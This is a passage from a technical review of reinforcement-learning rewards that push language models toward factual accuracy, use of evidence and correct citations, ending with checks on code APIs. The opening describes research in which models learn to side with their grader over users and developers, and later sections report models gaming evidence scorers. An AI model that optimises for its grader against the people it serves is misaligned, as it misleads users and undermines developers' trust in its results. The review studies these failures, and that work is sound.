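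A model might learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Højmark and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader, which is evidence that reinforcement learning had strengthened this tendency.

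Højmark and colleagues did not study rewards for factual accuracy, but if the same thing happened there, a model would learn to write claims that the verifier accepts. Most of those claims would also be true, so the problem would show only where the verifier makes mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to guard against this by evaluating their model with the original VeriScore, which uses different language models from the fast version they used in training. That makes it less likely that the model had merely adapted to one verifier. But both versions extract claims and search Google in much the same way, so they could make the same mistakes.

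*Baichuan-M3* describes another defence, in which software looks for answers that score well but have hidden faults, and drafts new scoring rules to penalise those faults. Medical experts review the rules before the team uses them in training, and the team retires a rule once the model stops breaking it. This makes the grader harder to exploit, but only in ways that have already been noticed.

### Applying these rewards to code

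None of these teams trained a code-specialised model. The Baichuan-M3 team trained a medical model, and the others used general Llama and Qwen models. In the coding tests that Chen, Asai and colleagues report, the binary reward did not noticeably harm performance, but those tests do not measure how often the model invents packages or makes false statements about software.

Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics alone may make factual errors more common. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models from around the start of 2025 with similar models that did not reason before answering. Claims by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were supported 44.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The rate for QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model, was 13 percentage points lower than for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models' reinforcement learning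 had focused on mathematics and code and neglected facts. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

The existing rewards would also miss many of the errors that matter most in code. When Chen, Asai and colleagues extracted claims for their version of VeriScore, they told the model to ignore code blocks, so an invented function inside a program would not affect the reward. Their binary reward covers the whole answer, but an answer fails only when a document contradicts it. Web pages rarely mention that a package does not exist, so an answer recommending an invented one could still receive the full reward. A reward for code would need to extract package and function names from the program and look them up in a registry or a library's list of functions, where a missing name is evidence of an error.

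## Training models to find evidence and judge claims

In the methods above, a separate verifier checks the claims, and the model in training does not have to search. Developers can also train a model to do the checking itself. The model receives a claim, searches for passages, reads them and decides whether the claim is true, and its reward depends on the result.

### One episode

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models in this way with GRPO. Suppose the claim is "Pillow is a fork of PIL, and programs import it as `PIL`." An episode would go like this:

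1. The model writes a plan, such as checking the two halves of the claim separately.
2. It writes a query, for example "Pillow fork of PIL". Software runs the search and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, each with an ID.
3. The model reasons about the passages and can then search again, up to three times in all.
4. It gives a verdict (support, refute or not enough information) and lists the IDs of the passages behind it.
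5. A program compares the verdict and the IDs with the known ones and calculates the reward.

The formula is

reward = 2 × validity × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + evidence + format

The evidence term is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. Format is 1 if the model followed the required layout. Validity is 1 if the model listed all the correct passages, 0.5 if it listed more than half of them, and 0 otherwise. When the right verdict is "not enough information", validity is always 1, because these claims often have no clear evidence.

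Suppose passages A and B are the correct evidence and C is irrelevant. All five answers below have the right format.

| Verdict | Passages listed | Full reward | Reward for verdict and format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A and B | 4 | 3 |
| Right | A, B and C | 3.67 | 3 |
| Right | A | 1.5 | 3 |
| Right | C | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | A and B | 2 | 1 |

In the last column, only the verdict is rewarded, so a right verdict earns 3 whatever evidence the model lists. With only three possible verdicts, a guess is often right, and GRPO then reinforces every token of the answer, including the ID of the irrelevant passage. Under the full reward, a right verdict with passage C as evidence scores less than a wrong verdict with the correct evidence.

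This also happened in training. When He and colleagues removed the evidence term, the quality of their Qwen model's evidence rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. When they kept that term but removed the validity term, the share of answers with all the correct passages dropped sharply after about 60 steps and only partly recovered.

The table gives averages over five sets of claims, calculated from the paper's results.

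| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and exactly the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 54.4% | 24.5% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 53.7% | 24.4% |
| with reinforcement learning, evidence supplied | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| with reinforcement learning and search | 63.8% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 59.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 68.5% | 38.0% |

The trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the stricter measure but gave fewer correct verdicts. The stricter measure favours the trained model, because GPT-4o had not been trained to pick the passages the test counts as correct.

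The average also combines very different results for different kinds of claim. On scientific claims, the trained model got both the verdict and the evidence right for 11% of supported claims and 15% of contradicted ones. Its success rate was 90% for claims with too little information, but He and colleagues relaxed the evidence requirement for those. The model improved much more on FEVER, a set of mostly short, simple claims, where its success rate rose from 5% to 46% for supported claims and from 2% to 47% for refuted ones.

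### Searching the live web

Veri-R1 searches a fixed local collection of text. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check claims on the live web, with up to 30 searches and page visits per claim. Its software hides fact-checking sites, undated pages and anything published after the claim, to keep the model from copying a published verdict.

The model first learned to imitate 4,361 successful investigations by a larger model, in which GPT-5.1 had reviewed every step after the first. Reinforcement learning then used 7,483 claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earns 1 point, the correct format 0.05 and a short search up to 0.15. The search bonus requires more than three calls, so the model can't earn it by stopping almost at once. The bonus halves for every two calls beyond the shortest successful search in the group.

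Wang and colleagues tested the model on six sets of claims, three of which had also supplied training claims. The table shows their accuracy figures, averaged separately for those three sets and the other three.

| Model | Sets also used for training | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| after imitation | 66.6% | 48.9% |
| after reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 56.7% |
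| GPT-5.4 with search | 73.8% | 56.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved results on both groups, but the small model's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the kinds of claim it was trained on. Matching GPT-5.4 on the others is still a good result for a model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.4 used its provider's search tool instead of the restricted one.

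OpenFC's reward has no term for evidence, and the paper's main tests measure only verdicts. On one test set, reinforcement learning cut exact repeats of queries and page visits from 8.27% to 0.19%. The model therefore learned to search less wastefully, but this doesn't show that the pages it found support its verdicts.

### Right answers that ignore the search results

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined search agents whose training had rewarded only the final answer. One of them, Search-R1, answered 48.0% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its written reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text 68.5% of the time, as rated by a judging model. A version with an extra reward for format answered 48.8% correctly but made proper use of the text only 24.1% of the time. It often issued its next query without discussing the results of the previous one.

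The judge sees only the written reasoning. The passages remain in the model's input, so the model may have used them without mentioning them. But when the reasoning doesn't mention them, a reader can't tell what the answer is based on.

Zhou and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning that uses the retrieved text, introducing it gradually after the first pass through the training data. Over seven sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the use of evidence rose from 60.8% to 69.7%. When the reward was in place from the start, the use of evidence reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to satisfy the evidence scorer before it had explored enough ways to find answers. The same scorer supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the gain in the use of evidence may reflect what that scorer accepts.

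### EvidenceRL

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence more weight. Its models receive a case, sometimes with retrieved documents, and must give an answer with reasoning, without searching. In the medical test, the case is an intensive-care patient's record and the answer is a list of five possible heart diagnoses.

To score the evidence, a second model reads the reasoning alongside one section of the record at a time. It estimates the probability that the section implies the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it:

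support = P(implies) − P(contradicts)

The software keeps the score furthest from zero. If a scan gives 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the physical examination gives 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, the final score is 0.75. A contradiction in one section therefore doesn't affect the final score if another section supports the claim more strongly.

Correctness is the share of the five diagnoses that closely match a recorded one. With the paper's weights, the total simplifies to

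reward = format + correctness + support + 1

An answer with five correct diagnoses and neutral evidence, which has a support score of 0, earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. An answer with three correct diagnoses and a support score of 0.75 earns 1 + 0.6 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.35, so supporting evidence can outweigh two wrong diagnoses.

The table shows results for two small models. F1 combines precision and recall for the first three diagnoses. Evidence-only preference training uses pairs of answers, one with strong support and one with weak support, whether or not the answers are correct.

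| Training | Llama 3.2 3B: F1 | Llama: correct and supported | Gemma 3 4B: F1 | Gemma: correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 31.8% | 44.2 | 35.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 | 41.3% | 39.9 | 28.4% |
| Evidence-only preference training | 38.7 | 37.9% | 46.3 | 47.6% |
| EvidenceRL | 54.5 | 61.6% | 46.8 | 42.4% |

EvidenceRL did best on both measures for Llama. It also cut wrong diagnoses with contradicted reasoning from 11.6% to 2.4% of that model's predictions. For the Gemma models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, the evidence-only method produced more diagnoses that were both correct and supported.

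Rewarding Llama only for correctness and format still raised its average support score from 0.45 to 0.56, and F1 reached 57.5. Adding the evidence term raised support to 0.77 but lowered F1 to 54.5. So an outcome reward doesn't always harm the use of evidence, and an evidence reward can lower accuracy.

Tamo and colleagues rescored the answers with a model not used in training. The share of correct and supported diagnoses still rose for all five trained models, by 1 to 16 percentage points, compared with 5 to 30 under the training scorer. The team suggests that the gains were smaller because the second scorer lacked medical training. Alternatively, the models may have partly adapted to the first scorer.

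On bar-exam questions, EvidenceRL raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were both correct and supported from 18.8% to 41.0%. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a gain well within the margin of error for such a small test.

### Rewarding citations

A reward for cited answers needs to cover several sources at once. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on questions that require a chain of discoveries, such as identifying a person through an employer and a birthplace. Before training, a language model splits each question into single statements with blanks for the unknown names. A statement counts towards the reward only if the answer fills in its blanks, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer.

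The reward for an answer is

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (share of statements that count / highest share in the group)

The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one right answer satisfies eight of ten statements, the most in its group, and another satisfies four, they earn 1.0 and 0.85. Both would earn 1 if only the outcome counted. A wrong answer earns nothing for its citations, and when Zhang and colleagues rewarded citations in wrong answers too, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks.

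They compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model. The first column shows average accuracy on four search benchmarks, with a context long enough to hold more search results than in training. The other columns show per-question averages on a set of questions that all three versions solved.

| Training | Accuracy | Pages cited | Supported statements, out of 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.6% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
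| plus outcome reward | 37.0% | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| plus outcome and citation reward | 43.0% | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The outcome reward made the agent's citations worse even on questions it answered correctly. The agent tended to find an answer from the last few clues and skip the rest. With the citation reward, it checked more of the clues, but about a third of the statements still lacked support.

A citation can also be real without supporting the sentence it follows. *Chaining the Evidence* only partly prevents this, because its judge pools all the cited pages, so the agent can cite a page for one statement when it supports another. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025) is stricter because it scores each claim against its own citations, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, and 0 for no support or for a missing citation where the claim needs one.

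Checking only the form of citations is much weaker than checking whether they support the text. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a reward term for whether citations point to retrieved text, how many there are and how evenly they are spread. Six valid, evenly spaced citations could earn the full reward on that term even if none supported the text, so any protection against unsupported claims has to come from its separate reward for content. *ATTRICITE* (2026), which trains a model to find the paper a passage should cite, accepts only papers that the model has retrieved, which rules out invented references but not irrelevant ones.

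### Wrong sources and the cost of searching

None of these rewards directly tests whether a source is true. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the evidence can carry over into well-supported answers. OpenFC's reward depends on verdicts by professional fact-checkers, so its model may learn to distrust some pages, but only when a bad page leads to a wrong verdict in training.

Planted evidence is easy to produce in software. An attacker who registers an invented package name also writes the package's description, and can publish a tutorial that recommends it. Honest mistakes can look just as convincing. A model that counts agreeing pages would have treated the many copied instructions for `react-codeshift` as independent support. *ToE* (2026) trains a search agent that can choose to look for counter-evidence, but this search helps only if somebody has published a correction. A registry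 lookup would have shown that `react-codeshift` did not exist, as long as nobody had registered the name yet.

Searching also takes time. OpenFC's trained model makes about nine calls per claim, so checking an answer with ten claims would take about 90. One training pass through the data, with eight attempts at each of the 7,483 claims, would take more than half a million calls. The actual training run took four and a half days on eight GPUs. Searching a fixed collection like Veri-R1's avoids network delays, but the collection goes out of date.

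### A half-remembered function

Claims about code are often easier to check because there is a better source than the open web. Suppose a user wants code that makes a photograph 200 pixels wide and 100 high. The model might name the Pillow function `shrink` or `resize`, and it might put either the width or the height first.

| Claim | Source that settles it |
|---|---|
| A package called Pillow exists | PyPI |
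| Programs import it as `PIL` | Pillow's documentation |
| The installed version has `resize` but not `shrink` | That version's documentation, or running code |
| The width comes first | That version's documentation, or running code |
| `resize` is not deprecated | That version's documentation |

Three lines of Python are enough for the third and fourth claims:

```python
from PIL import Image
small = Image.new("RGB", (400, 300)).resize((200, 100))
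print(hasattr(small, "shrink"), small.width, small.height)
```

The program makes a blank picture, resizes it and prints `False 200 100`. This output shows that the installed version has no `shrink` and that the width comes first. A web page might describe a different version, but this test runs on the installed one. A deprecated function usually still runs, though, so only the documentation can settle the last claim, about deprecation.

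For safety, the agent should check the registry and the package's origin before it installs anything, and run its experiments in a sandbox. According to *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a description helped an agent only when it contained something the readable code did not show. An agent that can open a library's source may therefore need the manual mainly to learn what the library is intended to do and what it guarantees.

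Running code checks only the cases that the agent tries. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested models on 741 Python functions that they could call but not read, and asked for a description of each. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4 from 2025, described more than 45% of the functions poorly. Most models did no better when they could call a function freely than when they were given two fixed examples. Models often stopped too early because they overrated their first explanation.

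Ashok and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a critic, a copy of the same model that could see the true description and score each step. Supervised fine-tuning had no effect, but the models trained with reinforcement learning explored more, and Qwen3-8B matched GPT-5-mini. This is a promising sign that models can learn to gather evidence by experiment, although the functions were small exercises, not parts of real libraries.

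### Training agents to read before they write

Little published work seems to train coding agents to consult documentation before they write a call. Several projects come close:

- ReCode, by Wu and colleagues, trains a model to follow a documented change, but the prompt already contains the document.
- *CodeScout* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train agents to find relevant code in a repository with ordinary terminal commands. They search source code, not manuals.
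- RLEF, one of the methods listed in the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), uses reinforcement learning with feedback from running the model's code. Such feedback can expose a wrong call, but only after the model has written it.

Prompts can change how much agents read before writing code, without any training. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), more prescriptive prompts led agents to read more documentation before their first attempt. With little reasoning effort, agents searched less and concluded too early that the library lacked a feature, so a shallow search can lead an agent to claim wrongly that a function doesn't exist.

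Finding the right page is not enough. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang and colleagues supplemented descriptions of the required functions with their source code, but this did not consistently help.

Much of the data for a suitable reward already exists. Cipollone and colleagues compiled version-by-version records of functions and arguments. Developers could turn these records into claims such as "this release of NumPy has `np.unique_values`", each with a known verdict and that release's manual page as the correct evidence. Veri-R1's reward would then apply almost unchanged. Rewarding an agent for opening the manual would not be enough when the task is to write code, because the agent could open the right page and still write an incorrect call from memory. The scorer would also have to run the finished program with the same version of the library.
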